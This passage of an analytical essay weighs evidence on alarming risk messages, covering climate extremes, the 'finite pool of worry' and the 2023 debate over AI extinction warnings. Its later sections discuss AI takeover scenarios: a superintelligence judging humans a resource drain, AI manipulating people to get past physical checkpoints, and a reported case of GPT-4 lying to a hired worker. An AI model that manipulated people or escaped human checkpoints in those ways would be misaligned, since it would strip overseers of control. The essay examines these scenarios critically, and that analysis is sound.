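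It is also unclear how much the coverage misled people. An earlier Inkstain post cites surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. The false balance later faded. McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and others examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in five English-speaking countries and found that about 90 per cent represented the human role in climate change accurately.

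### The argument over the unlikely extremes

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of extreme warming could matter more than the warming we expect. His argument depends on "fat tails", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Suppose each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does four times as much damage. Each degree then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, so the least likely outcomes contribute the most. If each extra degree is only a tenth as likely and damage still quadruples, each degree adds less than half as much expected harm as the one before, and the extremes hardly matter.

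Scientists know least about the part of the range that decides between these two cases. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied in 2011 that the extremes dominate only under special conditions, one of which is that people can't learn about the danger and act in time. People have decades to learn about warming, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that they can do much less about it if they learn late.

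Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, want scientists to study the worst outcomes much more. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They think warming could cause a catastrophe indirectly, by setting off wars, making several systems fail at once, or leaving humanity too weak to recover from another disaster. To show how sharply harm can increase, they cite an estimate that the chance of losing more than a tenth of the maize crop in the four regions that grow most of the world's supply rises from 7 per cent in any given year at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C.

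Part of Kemp and colleagues' case relies on likelihood. They cite an analysis, which Kemp also worked on, of the wording of IPCC reports. It found that the reports discuss warming of at least 3°C less than its probability would justify. That complaint still holds now that RCP8.5 has been retired, because Hausfather's figures give 3°C a nearly even chance if policies stay as they are. Extreme climate change, as Kemp and colleagues define it, is therefore not unlikely.

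Some of their other figures now look less reliable. Their estimate that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070 uses a scenario called SSP3-7.0, which has higher emissions than any of the new scenarios. The new scenarios also assume a larger population, which would raise the estimate slightly. They also cite the IPCC for an 18 per cent chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, which leaves at most about a one-in-three chance that sensitivity falls outside it in either direction.

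The rest of the case depends on the reaction the danger calls for. Kemp and colleagues argue that knowing the worst can compel people to act, and they think the idea of "nuclear winter" did this for disarmament in 1983. But the campaign against nuclear weapons had held its largest American rally, in New York, in June 1982, before most people had heard of nuclear winter, which weakens the example. They are more persuasive about particular decisions. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could cause abrupt warming if the spraying stopped. Nobody can sensibly accept or reject that risk without knowing how bad unchecked warming might be. Kemp and colleagues also suggest a treaty under which countries would make stronger commitments if measurements showed that an abrupt change was approaching.

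Most of this supports research, which specialists can do without much publicity. Critics object mainly to how the public hears about the extremes. In *How huge a deal is climate change, really?* (2023), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host Spencer Greenberg quotes the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on young people's fear that "the world will end in 12 years". The number seems to come from a deadline in a 2018 report, in which the IPCC calculated that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to keep warming to about 1.5°C.

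Greenberg's guest Misha Glouberman, a consultant who had looked into climate change as a layman, noticed that descriptions of the danger were more alarming than the estimates of harm. He found a web page that called climate change something like the greatest risk in human history and then said it might kill 250,000 people a year. By his figures, obesity kills 6 million. He concluded that climate change will most likely be a problem on the scale of obesity, smoking or car accidents, though he accepts that something much worse is possible.

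Glouberman relied partly on a report from the Good Judgment Project, which collects predictions from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The forecasters considered a world with seven degrees of warming by 2100, which is more than current policies are likely to bring, whether the degrees are Fahrenheit or Celsius. Even then, they thought grain yields per hectare would be higher than today. They gave a 58 per cent chance that heat would kill more than 1.2 million people a year, compared with about 225,000 in 2023, and expected annual flood deaths to rise from about 7,000 to 13,000.

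These numbers are a useful check on claims that the world will end, but they leave a lot out. The figure of 250,000 deaths resembles a World Health Organization projection that covers only malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Separate forecasts for heat and floods also omit the risk Kemp and colleagues fear most, that one failure will set off another. Average harvests could keep improving while bad years became far more common. And superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can predict 2100.

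Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, had a different objection. She told Greenberg that she dislikes forecasts about societies because people accept them and behave accordingly. She recalled that she and other experts had expected nothing to come of the 2015 Paris climate summit, but beforehand told anyone who asked that the future depended on us. She thinks that if they had been frank, 140 heads of state would not have attended.

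She may be right about Paris, where countries did reach an agreement. But the experts she describes kept their real estimate to themselves because they feared how others would react, much as the government's flu advisers did in 1976. Once the public learns experts do this, it has reason to discount whatever they say next. The experts could have been honest and still given leaders a reason to go by saying that they expected failure but that a large turnout would improve the odds.

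Cutting emissions reduces both the likely harm and the risk of extremes, so for most practical purposes the dispute over extremes matters less than its intensity suggests. In Hausfather's results, going from current policies to a scenario that aims to stay below 2°C lowers the middle estimate of warming for 2100 from 2.9 to 1.8°C, and the top of the range, which the climate has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, from 3.9 to 2.7°C. A campaigner who wants lower emissions can therefore argue from the likely harm alone. The extremes matter more to decisions about how much to spend, or whether to prepare for emergencies such as several harvests failing at once.

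### What alarming messages do

Under the reaction standard, whether to frighten people about the climate depends on whether fear would make them act or give up, however likely the frightening outcome is. Kemp and colleagues concede that the evidence on fearful and hopeful messages is mixed, even in studies that pool the results of many others.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues later ran one of the largest trials, testing 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

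- A message designed to arouse negative emotions did most for sharing, raising people's willingness by 12.1 per cent.
- Making climate change feel closer to home did most for belief, which rose by 2.3 per cent.
- Writing a letter to someone in a future generation did most for policy support, which rose by 2.6 per cent.
- No intervention got people to do more of the tree-planting task, and several made them do less.

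The effects were mostly limited to people who already accepted that climate change was real. Alarm was much better at getting people to spread a message than anything in the trial was at getting them to do something laborious. That would help explain why alarming claims are so common, whether or not they are useful. But the trial measured what people did within minutes of one exposure, so it doesn't show how years of frightening news affect voters, or whether sharing a message eventually leads other people to act.

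Fear probably affects people differently. The introduction to *Climate anxiety impairs sustained attention* (2025) reviews research in which climate anxiety moves some people to act and interferes with the daily lives of others, depending partly on how well they manage their emotions. A campaign that seems to have no effect on average could be motivating some people and discouraging others.

### Whether people have a finite pool of worry

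Pinker's claim that people have a finite budget of anxiety resembles the "finite pool of worry", a hypothesis by the Princeton psychologist Elke Weber that when people become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. If so, every scare about something unlikely reduces concern about something likely. The 2008 financial crisis gave the idea some support, because people in Britain and the United States seemed to become less concerned about the climate during the recession.

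The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, since few events have frightened so many people so suddenly. Attention to climate change fell. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. As the virus spread in the spring of 2020, they shared 80 per cent less material about climate change. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and then dropped again.

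The political scientist Oleg Smirnov found that Twitter posts about the climate changed in tone as well as volume, according to WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). The posts contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). Smirnov takes this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But the people who posted about the climate during the pandemic may not be the same people who posted before it, so the calmer tone doesn't show that anyone had become less worried.

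Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent said climate change and 33 per cent said COVID-19. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half.

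*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022), a larger survey, followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021 and did find a small but statistically significant decrease in worry about climate change, mainly among people born before 1980. The decrease was far smaller than the collapse in online discussion.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Their conclusion is more credible because Weber, who had the most reason to hope for a different one,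 was among them.

Some researchers suspect that one threat can make people more worried about another. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly concerned about extreme weather caused by climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe the first group as 2.35 times "more likely" to be highly concerned, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gap sound bigger than it is. Some people also give high answers to any question about how bad things are, which may explain part of the gap. Since nobody interviewed the same people before the war, the survey can't show that the war made them more worried about extreme weather.

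Pinker's scarcity argument therefore holds for attention but not, on this evidence, for anxiety. The pandemic drew attention away from climate change about as strongly as any subject could, yet it hardly reduced concern about the climate. An asteroid scare is unlikely to do more, and so are warnings about AI, which some critics say displace climate concern. But climate change may be unusual. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. A newer or less familiar danger might be easier to displace. They also found that people who had heard about climate protests, wildfires or melting glaciers had not become more concerned than people who hadn't. If news has little effect on worry, it is less surprising that concern hardly fell when there was less climate coverage.

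Losing attention could still do harm if politicians act only on what voters are talking about. There is some evidence that support for action depends more on how threatened people feel. In *Credible Threat* (2020), people who saw climate change or the pandemic as a greater threat were more willing to have the government pay for research to reduce it. But reminding people of another crisis can also change what they say they support. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. In a similar experiment in Germany, by Rinscheid and Koos, the war in Ukraine did not affect people's willingness to support climate action.

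## The 2023 dispute over warnings of extinction by AI

Climate scientists mostly agree on how much warming is likely but argue about the extremes. In 2023 AI researchers disagreed about whether the extreme outcome, human extinction, was a realistic possibility, and some thought that even discussing it in public did harm.

The dispute came to a head over a 22-word statement published on 30 May. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

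In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". They deliberately proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that a menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* interview *Q&A* (2023). Leaving out remedies made the statement easy to sign but hard to judge by the reaction standard, because the signatories asked for attention without saying what it should lead to. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in the same interview that such warnings would be useful if they got governments to start managing the technology.

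The AI research group fast.ai replied the next day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which objects that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change were already happening. It adds that if the signatories believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them ought to close their data centres at once and give governments control.

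But urgency depends on how long the response takes as well as how soon the danger arrives. An asteroid that takes eight years to deflect is urgent nine years before the impact. Bengio similarly argued in an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that people should start work on the danger immediately, whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty, because the world had spent decades doing very little about climate change.

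In late June the editors of *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" presumably implies that extinction isn't a real risk, which is a claim about likelihood. The editors also made a claim about how people react to the warnings when they called them unconstructive. They supported this second claim by arguing, as Marcus still does, that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investors, and they added that it weakens the case for regulation.

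### Price's rule for when a danger can be ignored

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly wrote a careful reply to *Nature*. Both had a stake in the subject, as Price had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Connelly was then its director. In July, in *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) urged the editors to reconsider. *Nature* printed a letter from them on 3 October, and later that month Price published a longer version under his own name.

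Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He shortens this to "big bang, low bar" and hopes the slogan will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because one kind of error is worse than the other, and Price's rule rests on the same reasoning. If wrongly ignoring a danger could end humanity, he puts the burden on whoever wants to ignore it.

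People who dismiss the danger also have to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of extinction is one in a billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the true risk in that case would be 1 per cent, the sceptic should put the overall chance at about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the original estimate. Price doubts that many people who dismissed AI risk in 2023 had made this allowance.

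His main example is the launch of *Challenger*. Six months before it, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, warned the company's managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, Thiokol at first recommended a delay. One NASA official replied that he was appalled, another asked whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

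The shuttle's full record fits the NASA engineers' estimate of one loss in about 100 launches far better than the managers' target of one in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, or about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the risk per launch had been one in 100,000, and 39 per cent if it had been one in 100.

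Price accepts that the AI case is different in some ways. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, and they were worried about the next morning's weather. In 2023 AI researchers were warning about machines that nobody had designed yet. NASA also had officials whose job was to listen to the engineers, although they did it badly. Nobody had that job for AI, so Price thinks the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including the editors of *Nature*.

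Price offers the accident rate of commercial aviation as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk of extinction. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights.

It is crude partly because he doesn't specify what counts as a flight. It could be one new AI model, one year of AI development or the whole period in which people build superhuman AI. If companies release a thousand models, a limit of one in 10 million for each model allows a total risk of about one in 10,000.

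The limit is also generous, because an airliner carries only a few hundred people. On a flight with 200 people aboard, a one in 10 million chance that everyone dies means 0.00002 expected deaths. To keep expected deaths that low when 8 billion lives are at stake, the chance of extinction would have to be one in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe, so someone who applied the rule mechanically could never dismiss a story in which everybody dies, however implausible.

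Price avoids this by also telling people to listen to experts, even when the experts bring bad news and others attack their motives. The warnings about AI came from prominent scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, which is a much better reason to take them seriously than the number of lives at stake. Other prominent scientists disagreed with Russell. Price answers that sceptical experts need to be far more certain than worried ones, and this is persuasive as long as taking a warning seriously does little harm.

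### Taking a danger seriously without publicising it

Price's rule is about when people may dismiss a danger, and it doesn't specify how much coverage the danger should get. Airlines inspect engines for cracks because missing one could kill hundreds of people, but passengers rarely hear about these inspections. Boisjoly needed to convince a handful of managers, so a front-page story would have helped him only because they wouldn't listen.

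Price thinks the rule should affect how people divide their time and money, but he doesn't suggest what share should go to the risk of extinction. He recommends that researchers work on immediate and long-term dangers together. Price and Connelly find it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a good reply to anyone who wants no discussion of extinction, but a weaker one to an editor who wants less of it, because a front page has room for only a few stories.

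The low bar also applies only to modest responses. A hospital will run a quick test on almost anyone with chest pain because the test does hardly any harm, but it won't operate on all of them. The formula for the benefit of attention gives a similar result for AI. Suppose that halting AI development would remove half the risk of extinction, but would prevent the discovery of medicines and so do harm equivalent to 10 million deaths. The halt would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were above one in 400. Research that removed just as much of the risk and did harm equivalent to 400 deaths would be worthwhile above one in 10 million. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should therefore support the research and oppose the halt. Price's argument makes it hard to justify ignoring AI risk, but gives much less support to drastic action.

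### The argument that extinction is too unlikely to be a priority

In the summer of 2023, three AI researchers from Montreal and one from Google argued the opposite in the magazine *Noema*. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that AI might kill millions of people, for instance if someone connected a faulty system to nuclear weapons. They also accept that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any mental task, could cause human extinction. But they consider this extremely unlikely and object to making its prevention a global priority.

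They first dispute the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. They write that one species destroys another by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing the environment, and that intelligence doesn't decide the outcome. Late in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They add that AI can't hunt us, that its carbon emissions were still small, and that it gets its electricity and computer chips from people. They argue that a superintelligence would know it depended on us and would try to keep us alive.

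The Devonian example is good evidence that the cleverest species doesn't always win, but it is an awkward choice for an essay meant to reassure, because the plants killed animals just by growing, without any hostility towards them. AI's dependence on people is a better reason for calm, but only while it lasts. Richards and colleagues concede that if machines ran every mine, power plant, chip factory and shipping route, a superintelligence might decide that humans were a drain on resources.

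They expect plenty of warning before that happens. An economy that runs without people would take many steps to build, and they regard each step as a "checkpoint" at which humans could see the danger growing and intervene. Their other checkpoints include building new data centres and autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. Until AI reaches some of these, they would rather governments dealt with surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.

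Richards and colleagues next argue that attention is finite. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can't study every danger. Laws written with superintelligence in mind might also make other problems worse. For example, restricting the public release of AI models could stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it could also protect monopolies and make companies less open about their systems. Only evidence can settle whether the warnings of 2023 took attention from other problems, but one step in the argument looks wrong regardless. They claim that prioritising extinction may hamper work on known harms and that "the converse is not true". But if researchers' time is limited, working on biased algorithms also leaves them less time to work on extinction.

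The essay's model of sensible priorities is the way the world treats asteroids. An impact could wipe out humanity, yet the world spends relatively little on preventing one, because a strike is unlikely and climate change is more pressing. But people can be relaxed about the largest asteroids because astronomers have spent decades finding most of them, and no similar survey existed for AI in 2023. The comparison does support the more modest claim that specialists can do useful work on a danger that isn't a global priority. Richards and colleagues want something similar for AI, with some research into extinction continuing alongside work that helps sooner, such as learning to detect manipulative behaviour in AI systems.

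### Whether the warnings repeat Pascal's wager

Richards and colleagues compare the case for worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because heaven would be an infinite reward. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the probability stops mattering. Richards and colleagues argue that anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss can similarly make it outrank every other problem, however unlikely extinction is.

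The comparison is fair to some arguments about extinction but not others, depending on how likely the person making the argument thinks extinction is.

| Claimed chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

If the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, it would deserve attention only if we treated extinction as infinitely or astronomically bad, for instance by counting everyone who might live in the distant future. That reasoning is very close to Pascal's wager, and people who use it should expect that objection. If the chance is one in ten, the case for attention doesn't depend on such extreme values, just as a surgeon who operates because a patient would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of dying doesn't rely on Pascal's wager.

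Many of the people who warned of extinction in 2023 put the chance at something like one in ten. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Munk AI debate* that he puts the chance of human extinction by AI within 50 years above 10 per cent. He may be badly wrong about the probability, but the comparison with Pascal doesn't show that he is. Richards and colleagues would have to show that the chance is tiny before they could use the comparison against him.

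They also ask why people who think the danger is plausible don't want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers would reject those measures because, at some level, they regard extinction as a remote possibility. This doesn't follow, because even someone who is very worried has good reason to oppose a drastic measure if it would fail or do great harm itself. Byrnes considered the danger very serious, but he was weakly against a ban on training large AI models that others had proposed that year. He writes that he also thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back.

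Company leaders have more trouble answering the question because they were building the technology they warned about. A chief executive could reply that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. But that is a reason to ask for laws that bind every company, and the statement the leaders signed didn't mention any.

### Which checkpoints look different now

The checkpoints are the most useful part of the *Noema* essay because anyone can see how they have held up. By late 2026, AI's mental limitations offer little of the reassurance they did in 2023. Richards and colleagues could point out then that the best models were easily fooled and sometimes failed to draw simple logical conclusions or work out what caused what. Today's models still make mistakes, but they do mathematics at the level of professional researchers and can work on long programming tasks alone.

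The essay describes any expansion of AI's infrastructure as a checkpoint under human control, since data centres "do not build themselves". People do still decide whether to build them, but since 2023 they have decided to build a great many, mostly for commercial reasons, and have rarely asked whether extinction had become more likely. Human control at a checkpoint gives little protection if the people in charge have strong reasons to keep going.

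The physical checkpoints have changed least. No country's economy could run without people, and AI still relies on human miners, electricians and factory workers. No government has announced an autonomous weapon of mass destruction, although a secret weapon would be harder to notice than a new data centre.

An AI might get past the physical checkpoints by persuading people to do the work for it. To counter this, Richards and colleagues recommended teaching the public to recognise manipulation by AI, much as companies train their staff to spot fraudulent emails. Such training is sensible against today's scammers but less reassuring as a defence against a superintelligence, and AI models have become much more persuasive since the essay came out.

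The essay also leaves out who should watch the checkpoints and what should happen when AI reaches one. Astronomers had settled both questions for asteroids before 2024 YR4 appeared, so they knew whom to notify when its chance of impact passed 1 per cent. In the 1976 swine flu campaign, nobody had named a trigger, and the government continued the campaign for months without an outbreak. The risk with AI is the reverse, that people will do nothing as one warning sign after another appears, because they never agreed which ones should count.

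### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, a few days before the *Nature* editorial, four scientists debated in front of a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). The table draws on interviews the speakers gave to The Hub beforehand and on a summary by Karl von Wendt, who agreed with the motion (von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*).

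| Speaker | Side | Chance of extinction by AI | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, MIT | For | Above 10 per cent | AI could pursue the wrong goals, obey murderous people or gradually replace humans in every important job |
| Yoshua Bengio, Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | For | No figure | Once AI is smarter than people, someone will misuse it or lose control of it |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Against | As small as from an asteroid | Engineers will make AI safe, and if they can't, nobody will build it |
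| Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute | Against | Negligible | AI has no desires of its own and will not match humans for a long time |

Von Wendt's summary originally gave Bengio's estimate of the danger as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to correct this, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI, not of extinction, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop where most of the researchers knew little about AI safety. The Stern Review's 0.1 per cent was likewise used to answer a different question from the one it was meant for.

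LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side, but their reasons partly conflicted. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years but would be safe. Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. If LeCun was right about the timing, Mitchell's main reason for calm was wrong, and the case for calm depended on whether engineers would succeed in making such AI safe.

Nobody in the debate seems to have disputed that an asteroid is a remote danger. Von Wendt recalls that Tegmark put the chance of being wiped out by one at 1 in 100 million. If that is a yearly figure, the chance is about one in a million per century, and Tegmark's figure for AI, more than 10 per cent, is at least 100,000 times as high. People whose estimates differ that much will disagree about coverage under almost any standard that takes account of likelihood.

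A chance of 1 in 100 million would also be below the limit Price takes from aviation, so even his rule might let LeCun ignore the danger if LeCun had good enough grounds for the figure. But his grounds were much weaker than those of scientists who estimate asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking thousands of objects. LeCun told The Hub that he had a possible design for safe AI, but he and his colleagues hadn't built it and so didn't know whether it worked.

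LeCun was also relying on a forecast about technology. He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them bigger could produce human-level intelligence. He didn't believe it could, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. The bet runs until 2028, but after three and a half years the leading companies are still building on these models, so his reasoning should be less reassuring now than it was in 2023.

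In the same interview, LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made so reliable that people fly without worrying. Price also used aviation, but as a measure of how safe AI would have to be. The history of flying supports Price's comparison better, because jets became safe partly through crashes that investigators could study, and nobody would be left to study an extinction.

Mitchell was more concerned about what alarming stories do to the public. She thought talk of human extinction could distort how people think about AI and might deprive them of some of its benefits. Her example was a report in the *New York Times* that the AI model GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to him so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 had no access to the web. A person had suggested using a hired worker and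 had typed in everything. This is a strong argument for more accurate stories about AI, though not necessarily for fewer of them.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. They first reported 61 per cent in favour, but the final tally was 64 per cent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

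The swing is too small, and the second vote too unreliable, to show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 60 per cent of the supporters and 69 per cent of the opponents answered the email, the second vote would have been 64 per cent in favour even if nobody had changed their mind. Nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing two well-known scientists deny it. The motion was only about whether the threat existed, so the vote doesn't show how much publicity the audience thought it deserved.

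### The fire chief and the outside observer

Byrnes argues that the two sides in the debate often talked past each other, including about how likely the danger was. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in a city, which seldom spread far because cities have fire departments and building codes. An outside observer can reasonably say that spreading fires are not much of a problem, but the fire chief has to treat them as an extremely serious one and think about them constantly.

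The observer and the chief are both right about the city, because the observer's probability takes the fire department's work into account, while the chief is thinking of what would happen without it. The forecast for the town behind the levee was ambiguous in the same way. If newspapers go by the observer's low figure, they will rarely write about fire. That does no harm as long as the city keeps paying for its fire engines, but if voters conclude from the lack of coverage that it can stop paying, the probability will rise.

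Byrnes doesn't think this was the main confusion in Toronto. He is more critical of how all four speakers switched between whether the danger existed, how soon it might arrive and what governments should do. He points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would still call it an existential threat, even though it was a century away. He also objects to Mitchell's confidence. Thirty years before the debate, people boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory, so he doesn't see how anyone could be 99 per cent sure what AI researchers would not achieve in the next thirty years.

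Mitchell dismissed the warnings as unscientific speculation. Byrnes replies by imagining that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year. Nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, but it would plainly not be negligible. Byrnes is right that a danger can be serious before anyone has a tested model of it. But his astronomers can see the spaceships, whereas superhuman AI didn't exist in 2023, and Mitchell disputed, among other things, whether it was on its way.

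The fire department comparison has a similar weakness. Cities had fire departments long before 2023, and anyone could check how well they worked. Nobody had a comparable record of keeping superhuman AI under control, so LeCun was like someone who calls a city safe because he expects it to set up a good fire department. His reason, as he told The Hub, was that people won't want dangerous machines, so companies have no incentive to build them. But airlines had no incentive to crash their planes either, and they still needed safety regulators and accident investigators to become as safe as they are.

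## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from AI's present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday because they were worried about the harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The complaint is still common. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) grants that the hasty adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, but objects that the press was covering "doomsday gibberish" instead. If the critics are right, the neglect of present harms counts against extinction warnings under the reaction standard.

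### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out happens when one problem loses attention or resources because another has gained them. AI's present harms could lose any of four things:

- space in the news;
- public concern;
- money for research and campaigning;
- the time of lawmakers and officials.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Voters might stay worried about biased hiring software while their legislature spends months on superintelligence.

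The loss also has to be measured against what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI last year, 40 of them on present harms. This year it runs 200, with 60 on present harms and 30 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, but the number of articles has risen. Neither change shows whether the extinction stories crowded out coverage of present harms. If the paper would have run 70 articles on present harms without the extinction stories, those stories displaced 10. If it would have run only 50, they added 10, perhaps by getting editors interested in AI.

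### The scholarly case and the main reply

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that extinction grabs headlines, so the public gives it too much weight and overlooks immediate threats. Many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, who have money at stake in how people think about AI. Meanwhile, AI is already hurting people. Medical researchers found that GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

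Jecker and colleagues also argue that shifting attention from algorithmic bias to extinction would be unfair, even if the total amount of attention to AI stayed the same. Bias falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged, whereas the people who warn of extinction are mostly well-educated white men in rich countries. The shift would therefore put these men's worries ahead of the injuries that bias causes.

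They also argue that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to other existential risks. They assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's survival, and conclude that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about those. But they give no estimates for this assumption, and governments could also remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

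They explain how attention could shift but don't measure whether it did, which is the main gap in their case. They cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists from 2023, the year of the extinction statement, in which 58 per cent said AI tools could entrench bias and 55 per cent said they could make fraud easier. If anything, this suggests scientists had not been distracted, but the evidence is weak because the poll was about the use of AI in science, where extinction would hardly come up.

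Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction claim into steps and look for evidence of each. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the team is not neutral either. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues answer each point:

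- Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the warnings.
- Executives already had influence because they were rich and powerful, and in industries such as tobacco and energy they usually used it to play down dangers.
- Companies do respond to present harms, because these damage their brands. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.
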